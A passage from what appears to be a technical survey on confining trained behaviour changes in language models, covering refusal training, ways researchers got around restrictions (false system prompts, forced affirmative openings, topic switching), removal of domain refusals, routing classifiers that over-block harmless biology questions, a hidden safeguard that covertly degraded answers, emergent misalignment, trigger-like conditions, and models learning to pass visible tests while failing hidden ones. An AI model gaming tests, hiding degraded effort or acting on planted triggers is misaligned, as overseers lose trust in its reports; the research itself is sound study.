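To test variety more directly, the researchers permitted only sentiment analysis and gradually added more kinds of refused task, while keeping the total number of refused examples at 2,048. Circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning on unseen requests when there were few kinds, but fine-tuning became much more effective as kinds were added, even though it had fewer examples of each. Circuit breakers tended to become less effective as variety grew, perhaps because it is hard to push many different hidden states away from their original positions at once.

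The number of examples mattered less. Most methods worked quite well with as few as 128, although results varied by task. For a bank with a limited budget, a few examples each of recipes, homework, poems and travel plans would probably be more useful than thousands of tax questions.

In a test of finer restrictions, the model had to perform one summarisation task, such as summarising news, and refuse other kinds of summary. Every trained method did well when the training data included these near misses as refused examples. When the data left them out, circuit breakers and the probe still did well, but fine-tuning did not.

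Training only on requests similar to the permitted task was not enough either. Circuit-breaker models trained to refuse only other summaries did very poorly at refusing unrelated requests. The refusal examples apparently need to include both similar requests and a wide range of others.

Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe when varied examples are available. Circuit breakers can be very effective, but small differences in the number of training steps changed their performance sharply, and the best layers to train on differed between models.

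### Changes at the end of the prompt

The researchers compared each token's hidden states before and after training to see how the trained models differed internally. Fine-tuning and DPO changed the hidden states of only the prompt's last few tokens, while circuit breakers changed them throughout.

A language model processes text from left to right and starts its answer from the hidden state of the final token. To make it begin with "I cannot", training only needs to alter the hidden states at the last few positions, and can leave the model's processing of the rest of the request mostly unchanged. On unseen reject tasks, fine-tuning and DPO made only small changes, again at the last few positions and mostly in deeper layers. Circuit breakers also made smaller changes on these tasks than on seen ones, but their changes were still clearly larger than those from the other two methods.

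Yunis and colleagues think this leaves "cracks" that a user can exploit. They tried to get around the restrictions in several ways, including a false system prompt, an opening such as "Sure, here's a response", and a conversation that switched from a permitted request to a forbidden one. Restricting the model with a system prompt or fine-tuning held up poorly, and DPO also had many failures. Circuit breakers and the probe were more robust but far from perfect, and on one task switching subjects weakened even the probe.

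The explanation fits this ranking, but it is far from proven. Circuit breakers act on hidden states by design, so it isn't surprising that they change more of them. They also differ from fine-tuning in other ways that could explain their robustness.

### Removing refusals in one domain

A developer may also want to remove refusals in one domain and keep them elsewhere. A security company might want a model that answers questions about hacking but still refuses to help with harassment. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tried this on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with cybersecurity and safety as the target domains, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*.

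They first collected prompts in the target domain that the model refused, 620 for Mistral and 700 for Qwen in the case of cybersecurity. They then used negative preference optimisation, which trains the model to make those refusals less likely and needs no examples of harmful answers. If q is the probability of a refusal under the new model divided by its probability under the original, the loss is

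loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β × log q)

where σ is the S-shaped function from earlier sections and β is a constant. When β is 1, the loss for one refusal simplifies to 2 × log(1 + q). It is about 1.39 at the start, when q is 1, and 0.19 when the refusal has become a tenth as likely. Making it a hundredth as likely lowers the loss only to 0.02. The pressure on the model therefore fades once the refusal is unlikely, which helps to limit damage to its other abilities.

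The researchers measured refusals in the two target domains and five others. The table gives refusal rates, in percent, for the original models and for the models with refusals on cybersecurity or safety removed.

| Test domain | Mistral | After cyber | After safety | Qwen | After cyber | After safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
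| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

The cybersecurity edit was fairly well contained. Its worst effect outside the target was a 30-point drop in Mistral's safety refusals. The safety edit affected nearly everything. In Mistral, it cut cybersecurity refusals, which it was supposed to leave alone, by a larger proportion than safety refusals (85 percent versus 61 percent).

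Part of the trouble may be that "safety" is a much vaguer label than "cybersecurity", and a person sorting prompts could easily put a request for malware under either. Mushtaq and colleagues also found that a direction representing safety in Mistral overlapped with prompts from all the other domains, while the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with safety. For Qwen, the two edits are harder to compare because the researchers trained a small set of added weights for cybersecurity but had to retrain the full model for safety.

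The safety edit barely affected general ability, lowering Mistral's MMLU score by about one point and Qwen's by 0.2. Small losses were to be expected, because the researchers had chosen versions of the models whose scores on part of MMLU stayed within 3 percent of the original. Once again, the MMLU scores did not reflect the changes elsewhere.

Adding refused examples from the other domains to the training data helped, but unevenly. After the safety edit on Mistral, cybersecurity refusals returned to 69.5 percent, slightly above the original rate, but bias refusals reached only 56.5 percent. When Mushtaq and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of added data, Mistral's cybersecurity refusals overshot to 99 percent and its privacy refusals rose from 28 to 43 percent. These increases are also failures of locality. The added examples covered the same domains as the test, so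 the results don't show how well refusals would recover in a domain the developer forgot to include.

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that developers can change refusals in cybersecurity without compromising a model's other ethical limits.

### Routing requests in Claude Fable 5

A company releasing a model may not want to rely on training to keep a restriction within its domain. Anthropic used routing for Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes separate AI systems, called classifiers, that detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competitor). When a classifier detects such a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead and the user receives a notice.

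This is a run-time gate in front of two models, as in SERAC. Fable has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to vetted partners with some of the safeguards lifted. The routing mainly restricts the system's capabilities, so it is only loosely a disposition edit. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that for developers using the API, the system by default blocks a flagged request without answering it, which is closer to a domain-restricted refusal.

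For cybersecurity, the gate has two stages. A probe that reads Fable's activations screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. In a test of attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. The original model can therefore run for a good part of a long task before the gate opens.

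The launch announcement reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure includes correct diversions and averages over all users, so it doesn't measure how often requests are wrongly diverted. If 40 of every 1,000 sessions concern biology and the safeguards trigger in all of them, the trigger rate is only 4 percent, even though every biology student gets the weaker model.

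Something close to this happened with Fable's safeguards. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous test from June 2026, gave Fable 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, or 36 percent, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. They blocked no questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security, but they blocked all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, compared with 11 of 15 on virology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered the weaker model, though it soon stopped doing so.

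Whether these were errors depends on how the target class is defined. If the class is dangerous biology, the giraffe question was plainly a false activation. But Anthropic had announced that Fable would fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry. Under that broader definition, the gate worked as intended and the test found no false activations, since all 43 blocked questions came from biology, chemistry or medicine.

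Anthropic chose the broad definition deliberately. Its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless, because a wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through. The same post announced a new cybersecurity classifier that stopped a recently reported way around the safeguards in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

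In August, Anthropic narrowed the range of biology requests that trigger a fallback. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), retraining the classifier on more detailed rules reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. If the new classifier still catches nearly everything it should, about 85 percent of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic no longer thinks it needs to divert.

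Fallbacks can become less frequent without better detection if the target class shrinks. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch page for a later version, Anthropic promises programmers about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that reduction comes from now allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities.

At launch, Fable also had a hidden safeguard against helping competitors develop frontier language models. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective through methods such as altered prompts, steering vectors or fine-tuning. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, the company replaced the safeguard within days with a visible fallback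 to Opus 4.8. In a statement Willison also quotes, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can target requests more narrowly and produce very few false positives.

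## Why trained changes spread outside their class

Fine-tuning a model to change how it answers one kind of request can also change how it answers others. For example, Mushtaq and colleagues' safety edit lowered refusals in nearly every domain they tested. By contrast, the classifiers in front of Claude Fable 5 can send a request to the wrong model, but they don't change how either model answers other requests.

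Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of a trained change spreading outside its class. A model fine-tuned to behave badly in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, often begins to behave badly in many unrelated settings. This case suits research on spread because the training data have a clear subject and the bad behaviour is easy to recognise elsewhere.

### Bad advice about medicine only

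In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't learn only to give bad medical advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) describe the set-up in a talk with the same title. GPT-4o wrote harmless questions, each with one correct and one subtly wrong answer, and the researchers trained models on the wrong answers. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions and collected 400 answers. One answer was that men are leaders whom women must support, and another was that AIs are the superior choice because they are more rational.

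After training on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. The researchers then mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the misalignment still spread when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. The general rate fell to zero only when they diluted the bad advice to a ratio of 1 to 12, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

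A penalty on changes elsewhere worked much better:

total loss = loss on the bad medical advice + λ × average KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

For the other subjects, GPT-4o rewrote each medical example as a parallel one in a field such as finance. When the penalty weight λ was large enough, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model can therefore learn the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning produces the general one.

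With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained change. The penalty had apparently made the general change too small to notice, but had not replaced it with a narrow one.

To find out why training prefers the general solution, the researchers compared three pairs of solutions, each with one narrow and one general. The first pair were steering vectors, the second were rank-1 LoRA adapters, and the third were rank-32 LoRA adapters, whose higher rank allows a more complex change. All six solutions acted on layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

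Efficiency was measured by scaling each trained change up or down and recording the loss on the medical training data. The general solution, which was trained only on medical data, reached a lower loss with a smaller change. The narrow solution fitted the medical data less well even at its best size.

For stability, they added noise to the trained change x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y

where y is noise at right angles to x and ε sets the amount. At an ε of 0.6, for example, the formula keeps 0.8 of the original change. At every noise level, and in all three pairs, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. The researchers also took narrow models, removed the penalty and continued training, and the models went back to the general solution.

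A third measure was how much a change of a given size altered the model's predictions on ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining. The general solution altered them more than the narrow one did. This suggests that the general solution uses a concept the model already relies on widely, though Soligo and colleagues did no pretraining experiments to check. They also acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested whether the measures can predict how a new change will spread.

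### The cost of a gate

It is still odd that a model fits medical data better by giving bad advice about everything than by giving bad advice only about medicine. Commentators on the result conjecture that a model giving bad advice everywhere has only the bad advice to learn, while a narrow model must also learn to give it only when the question is medical, and its training loss is high whenever it gets this wrong.

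A few gate failures can give a narrow model a higher training loss than a general one. The loss for an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer, so it rises steeply as p approaches zero. Suppose each answer is a single choice and a general model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.90 on every medical question. Its loss is 0.105. A narrow model gives the bad answer 0.95 on the 97 percent of questions where its gate works and 0.01 on the other 3 percent. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.92, but its loss is 0.97 × 0.051 + 0.03 × 4.605, or about 0.19.

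A gate helps only on questions outside medicine. A purely medical dataset contains no such questions, so training on it provides no benefit to offset the drawback of adding a gate. The penalty on other subjects makes the gate useful during training.

One objection is that language models recognise medical questions easily and could open the gate whenever they are in doubt. Defenders of the conjecture reply that it doesn't require the gate to fail completely. A question about an aching jaw might be medical or dental, and a model that assigns only a 95 percent probability to its being medical has to lower its confidence in the bad answer accordingly. If the defenders are right, a narrow model's confidence in bad advice should fall as questions become less clearly medical, which researchers could test.

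An experiment on a different task gives the conjecture some indirect support. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B 25 rules such as "if a request for an email names no recipient, ask for one". This rule doesn't apply when the user asks for a thank-you email to Maya, so the model should answer with a label that means no action. The table gives the percentage of correct responses to new prompts of each kind.

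| Training examples per rule | Rule applies | Rule does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 92.7 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 89.3 | 68.0 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 77.3 |
| 12 | 92.0 | 94.7 |

The model learned what to do almost at once but took much longer to learn when not to do it. However, the untrained model also scored zero in the last column, presumably because it didn't know the label, so the first two zeros may partly reflect unfamiliar vocabulary.

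Even if the conjecture is right, it doesn't explain why bad medical advice and contempt for women are part of the same easily learned change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark paper from November 2026, still describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested.

### How far a change travels

If the general solution is easier to learn, adjusting the usual training settings shouldn't do much to prevent spread. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They found no strong example of a run in which the trained behavior spread less while the model fit the training data equally well.

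Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more exact pattern. They trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, with many different settings, and measured how often the behaviour appeared there and in other domains. For each pair of domains, the results fell close to a single line:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

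Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Suppose α is −0.8 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe advice on 50 percent of medical questions would also give it on about 21 percent of DIY questions. If the medical rate were 84 percent, the DIY rate would be about 42 percent.

Changing the learning rate, training length or weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) mostly moved a model along its line, reducing spread by making the model learn less. Using LoRA instead of training all the weights also made little difference. In the largest Qwen model tested, neither LoRA nor weight decay changed the slope β by more than 0.13.

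The lines are less reliable for a model left out of the fit. For such models, the rate inside the domain typically explained 67 percent of the variation in the rate outside it for unsafe advice, and 94 percent for sycophancy.

In tests of sycophancy, a model that learned to flatter users about law flattered them about as often on finance, security and sports. This is discouraging for a developer who wants candour only in code review, because candour is close to the opposite of flattery. But Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test candour, which may behave differently.

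Spread also varies from prompt to prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) recorded the original model's hidden states for 822 user prompts and measured how far each was from the average hidden state of the training prompts. After training, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before training. These correlations are between averages of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would probably be less accurate.

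Both the format and the subject of the training data affected the result. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks with the same content, and insecure code as advice. Training on the rewritten data produced less misalignment on general questions, with an average drop of 52.5 percent across their models and datasets.

Soligo and colleagues extracted steering vectors for misalignment from models trained on different bad data and found cosine similarities above 0.8 between them. Removing one model's vector from the others made them behave well again. Li and colleagues dispute part of this account. In an Olmo model, they found a similarity of 0.77 between the vectors for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code vector from the medical model made it more misaligned. There may therefore be several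 general solutions, and which one a model learns seems to depend partly on the format of its training data.

Spread and dependence on context can also occur together, because, as Dubiński and colleagues suggest, each helps to lower the training loss.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to stop training before the behaviour spreads. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), this avoided emergent misalignment in 71 percent of cases when the training data was insecure code. When the data was reckless medical advice, the misalignment appeared much earlier, and stopping in time always meant losing more than a tenth of what the model had learned about the task.

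How far a trained behaviour spreads can also depend on which layers a developer trains. Mukherjee and colleagues plotted the rate of a behaviour outside the training domain against the rate inside it. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a flatter line than training only the first three, in all ten pairs of domains. In the largest Qwen model, training the last three typically gave a slope 0.28 lower than training every layer. Once a model had learned the unsafe behaviour well, the behaviour therefore spread less at the same in-domain rate. The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy.

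Training only late layers may have a drawback. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, models trained this way correctly withheld the action 64.2 percent of the time, compared with 85.8 percent for those trained in middle layers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' result, because they tested other subjects, while the email to Maya is a near miss. Training late layers might reduce spread but increase false activations, so a developer who tries it should test for both.

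*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares several other remedies on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its KL penalty uses the harmful training examples themselves, so unlike Soligo and colleagues' penalty, it needs no data from other subjects. Another method adds a steering vector for "evil" during training, so that the weights shift less in that direction, and removes it afterwards.

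Interleaving mixes ordinary helpful answers into the training data, here as an extra 5 percent. In the improved version, the researchers choose answers that deliberately misaligned models find much less likely than the original model does. They score each one by

score = (misaligned models' average loss − original model's loss) ÷ original model's loss

with a small constant added to the denominator. An answer with losses of 1.2 and 0.8 would score about 0.5. They also leave out refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent.

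The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. A good conditional edit would have low percentages for general questions and keep those for the training subject close to the first row.

| Remedy | Medical training: general questions | Medical training: medical questions | Legal training: general questions | Legal training: legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 51.7 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
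| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6 | 35.8 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| "Evil" vector during training | 0.2 | 29.7 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Interleaving, random answers | 4.4 | 52.0 | 2.3 | 21.2 |
| Interleaving, selected answers | 1.5 | 52.4 | 0.8 | 21.7 |

The KL penalty and the vector reduced spread partly by suppressing the behaviour everywhere, so a conditional edit that used either would often fail to activate where it should. The KL penalty also blocked some harmless learning. In an algebra task that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy, but fine-tuning with the penalty reached 1 percent or less. On questions in Faroese, accuracy rose slightly with the penalty.

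The vector failed badly in a small experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for good answers. Practice alone raised accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3 to 90.7 percent. With the vector at low strength, accuracy stayed at 66.0 percent, and at high strength it fell to 38.3 percent.

Selected interleaving did best overall, but after medical training about 11 percent of the model's general answers were incoherent, roughly the same as with no remedy, compared with 0.5 percent with the KL penalty. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and the general test has only eight questions in three formats. The test measures harmful answers, so a model could pass even if its other answers changed a lot.

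It isn't clear why interleaving worked here when mixing in good advice had failed for Soligo and colleagues. One likely reason is that Kaczér and colleagues drew their examples from a broad collection of everyday requests. A separate comparison tested seven methods on Qwen3-8B with only about 300 examples of good behaviour, and a KL penalty on those examples beat both mixing and more elaborate techniques. The examples came from outside the model, so mixing taught it their style, while the penalty kept it close to its earlier behaviour.

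A penalty that protects other contexts without holding back the intended change needs a sample of out-of-class inputs, so the developer has to choose a locality target before training. With a run-time gate, the developer can leave that choice until the test. Because the penalty's sample shapes the edited model, testing on the same inputs would mostly measure how well the training worked. The developer needs a second sample for the test, preferably including some kinds of input that the first lacked.

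The first sample also has to resemble the inputs most at risk. In one experiment, researchers trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model also became more likely to accept wrong answers. Examples of correcting users about capital cities did not prevent this on the divisor problems, where prevention required examples of correcting wrong answers about divisors. Similarly, if a model is trained to be candid in code review, a penalty computed on poems and recipes might not stop the change from affecting its replies to a beginner who asks how to install Python.

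### OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality

Spread has also occurred, in a much less harmful form, in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT acquired a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, its use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that "goblin" was especially common in replies to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality.

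That choice added a system prompt asking for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to encourage the style, with a reward that applied only under the Nerdy prompt. Staff compared answers to the same problems and found that, in 76.2 percent of the datasets they examined, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI had thus unknowingly trained a habit conditional on a fixed prompt, which is among the easiest kinds of condition to detect.

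At first sight, the habit stayed where OpenAI had rewarded it. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its "goblin" mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives

Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7

all other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342

ratio: 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

The average Nerdy response mentioned the words about 78 times as often as the average response of any other kind. But when OpenAI tracked the words during training, it found that mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

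These two findings are compatible, as some invented rates show:

| | Mentions per 10,000 responses, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the Nerdy prompt | 78 | 780 |
| Without it | 1 | 10 |

The ratio is 78 and Nerdy accounts for two-thirds of all mentions both before and after training, yet the habit has become ten times as common in contexts where it wasn't rewarded. Comparing contexts after training can't detect this increase. A locality test would compare the rate in the unrewarded contexts before training (1) with the rate in those same contexts afterward (10).

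A change with no gate would produce roughly equal relative growth across contexts. Suppose training raises the log-odds of a mention, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], by the same amount in every context. An increase of 2.3 multiplies any small probability by about ten, whether it starts at 78 in 10,000 or 1 in 10,000. On this reading, the prompt made goblins more likely to begin with but did little to confine the effect of the reward.

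OpenAI has not published the actual rates or a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward. It says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

The habit could also spread through training data. Developers often use a model's answers for later fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5. The model had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. If answers written under the Nerdy prompt are reused in training without that prompt, the model learns the habit unconditionally. It then produces more such answers, which can enter the next round of training data.

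OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming assistant, to suppress these mentions.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the habit by fine-tuning two small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt, so training under a prompt close to the default changes the model more widely. Across four behaviours and 15 training prompts, changes tended to stay narrower when the training prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default, with an average correlation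 of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" is very close to the default. After training under that prompt, Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0 percent of answers under it and 39.4 percent under other prompts. The researchers then added a KL penalty for diverging from the original model when there was no special system prompt. The rate rose to 61.0 percent under the training prompt and fell to 4.5 percent under other prompts. In Llama, the rate under other prompts fell from 50.5 to 6.1 percent.

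The penalty thus protected prompts outside its sample, which is more encouraging than the capital cities result. But unlike in that case, the user's requests were similar in every context and only the system prompt changed. Protection was also weaker for a second behaviour, writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. In Llama, the rate of this cheating under other prompts fell from 87.1 to 24.5 percent.

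When Zhao and colleagues used a prompt called "Playful Mentor", mentions of goblins stayed mostly under that prompt without any penalty. Their rate there was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average elsewhere. A playful prompt alone therefore doesn't explain what happened at OpenAI, which used reinforcement learning and trained its models in many stages.

The order of those stages may matter. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no special prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under a different prompt. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and the others shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4. A restriction that works on a fresh model may therefore work less well on one with a longer training history.

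## Trained conditions that respond to similar cues

A change made by fine-tuning can be absent from ordinary answers and still appear when an input shares some feature with the training data. A test that uses ordinary questions can easily miss this false activation of a trained condition. Suppose one message in a hundred mentions the sea, and harmful answers occur only in response to 5 percent of those messages. The overall rate of harmful answers is then 0.05 percent, so a tester who reads 800 answers to typical messages has about a two-in-three chance of finding no harmful ones.

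Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment when the behaviour is harmful. They applied several remedies for emergent misalignment and confirmed that the models gave few or no harmful answers to standard questions afterwards. They then changed the questions to resemble the training data.

### Fish recipes and insecure code

Their first dataset consisted of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30 percent of the recipes were poisonous, then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to cooking. Each question also had a version set at sea or involving fish. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after training with 20 percent poisonous recipes, for the three questions the paper highlights.

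| Question | Ordinary version | Sea or fish version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | 0 | 4.3 |
| What to do when bored on a trip | 0 | 8.7 |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 0 | 1.4 |

The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions in any of the mixtures. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

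Someone bored on a fishing trip isn't asking for a recipe, so these questions fall outside the class of prompts on which the model was trained to do harm. The training data did little to mark that limit, because they included many safe recipes without fish but no safe answers about fish or the sea. They were equally consistent with "poison the fish recipes" and "be harmful whenever the sea comes up". SERAC's classifier had a similar problem with questions about an edited subject. The harm also went beyond poisoning. The model had learned something like a general willingness to do harm, which mentions of the sea triggered.

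The second experiment used insecure code as the harmful examples and helpful chat as the benign ones. Without a cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time in every mixture up to 90 percent insecure code. When a system prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format, the rate was 22.3 percent for a model trained on 20 percent insecure code and 25.0 percent for one trained on 90 percent. GPT-4.1's rates were higher, at 31.2 and 43.3 percent for the same two mixtures with the cue and up to 2.1 percent without it.

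Diluting the insecure code therefore barely changed GPT-4o's answers under the cue. For some questions, misalignment under the cue even peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code. Here too the two kinds of data differed in an obvious way, since the harmful answers were all code and the benign ones were chat. The model learned a fairly effective condition from the mixture, but it was closer to "anything formatted like code" than to "requests for code".

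Training on the benign chat afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time under the code-like format and almost never without it. Two of the eight questions still led to misaligned answers noticeably often.

### Inoculation prompting

The cue can also be a prompt that the developer added on purpose. Inoculation prompting, introduced in 2025, is used when the training data contain an unwanted trait alongside something worth learning. The developer adds a prompt to every training example instructing the model to show the trait, then leaves the prompt out when the model is deployed.

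The prompt is meant to leave the model with less to learn. If we treat each answer as a single choice, as in the last section, its loss is −ln p. If the original model would insert a security flaw with probability 0.01, the loss on an example with a flaw is 4.6, and training pushes hard to make flaws more likely. If a prompt asking for flaws already raises the probability to 0.6, the loss is 0.5 and the push is much weaker. But the model still learns something, and the prompt is present whenever it does. It can reduce its loss by learning to insert flaws only when the prompt or something similar is present, in which case the prompt has become a trained condition.

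Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt describing the assistant as malicious. Restoring that prompt brought back misaligned answers, as expected given its content. More worryingly, harmless prompts also brought them back, including some with instructions to be honest or to seek the truth. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code.

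Another experiment mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions that shared a distinctive format and whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. After fine-tuning without an inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers to questions in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. In nine of them, this suppressed the persona when the prompt was absent. When the prompt was restored, those nine gave the name almost 100 percent of the time, far more often than without inoculation.

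A prompt forbidding unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. One explanation is that an instruction and its opposite share a subject and most of their words, and the training data never contrasted the two, so nothing taught the model that the word "never" mattered. When asked to be funny in role-play, some models never gave the name and others gave it 90 percent of the time. These models differed only in their random seeds, so a developer who tests one training run may learn little about the limits of the next.

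Which cues bring back the persona also depends on the inoculation prompt. With another prompt, about answering personal questions as a famous person might, the persona returned only when the wording was very similar. Dubiński and colleagues treat the two prompts as examples and don't claim a general pattern.

### The model's own answers, and its reasoning

Inoculation prompting has a better record in industry. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic found that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in its own reinforcement learning, and now uses it to train Claude. Anthropic measured this without the training prompt, so the figure doesn't rule out a hidden condition. But its training differed from the experiments above in two ways that might weaken such a condition. In reinforcement learning, a model usually learns from answers it wrote itself (on-policy data),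 and Anthropic's models reasoned in writing before they answered.

To test the first difference, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. A model trained on its own answers should learn little from them, because the prompt already makes it produce them. To give the models something to learn, the researchers discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a".

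When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, it gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time under the exact training prompt, compared with 21.6 percent when it trained on Qwen's answers. It also showed no misalignment under a similar but harmless prompt or an opposite one. The condition became both narrower and weaker, which is what the developer of a conditional edit would want. The method also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but did not help Qwen3-32B.

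For the second difference, they trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that Qwen had written after reasoning step by step. Misalignment under the training prompt was 3.1 percent when the data included the reasoning, compared with 18.4 percent in an earlier run on answers written without reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for the false answer, for instance that the user wants one. This can explain only part of the improvement, because the rate was only 6.3 percent when they deleted the reasoning and kept the final answers. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the reasoning being in the training data. The answers themselves may have been different, or the empty markers where the reasoning had been may have acted as a cue.

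### Any constant feature can become a condition

A prompt can confine a trait without mentioning it. Riché and Warncke count a trait as conditionalized if it is substantially stronger when prompts contain some pattern than across a diverse set of prompts without that pattern, so a conditionalized trait can still be fairly common when the pattern is absent.

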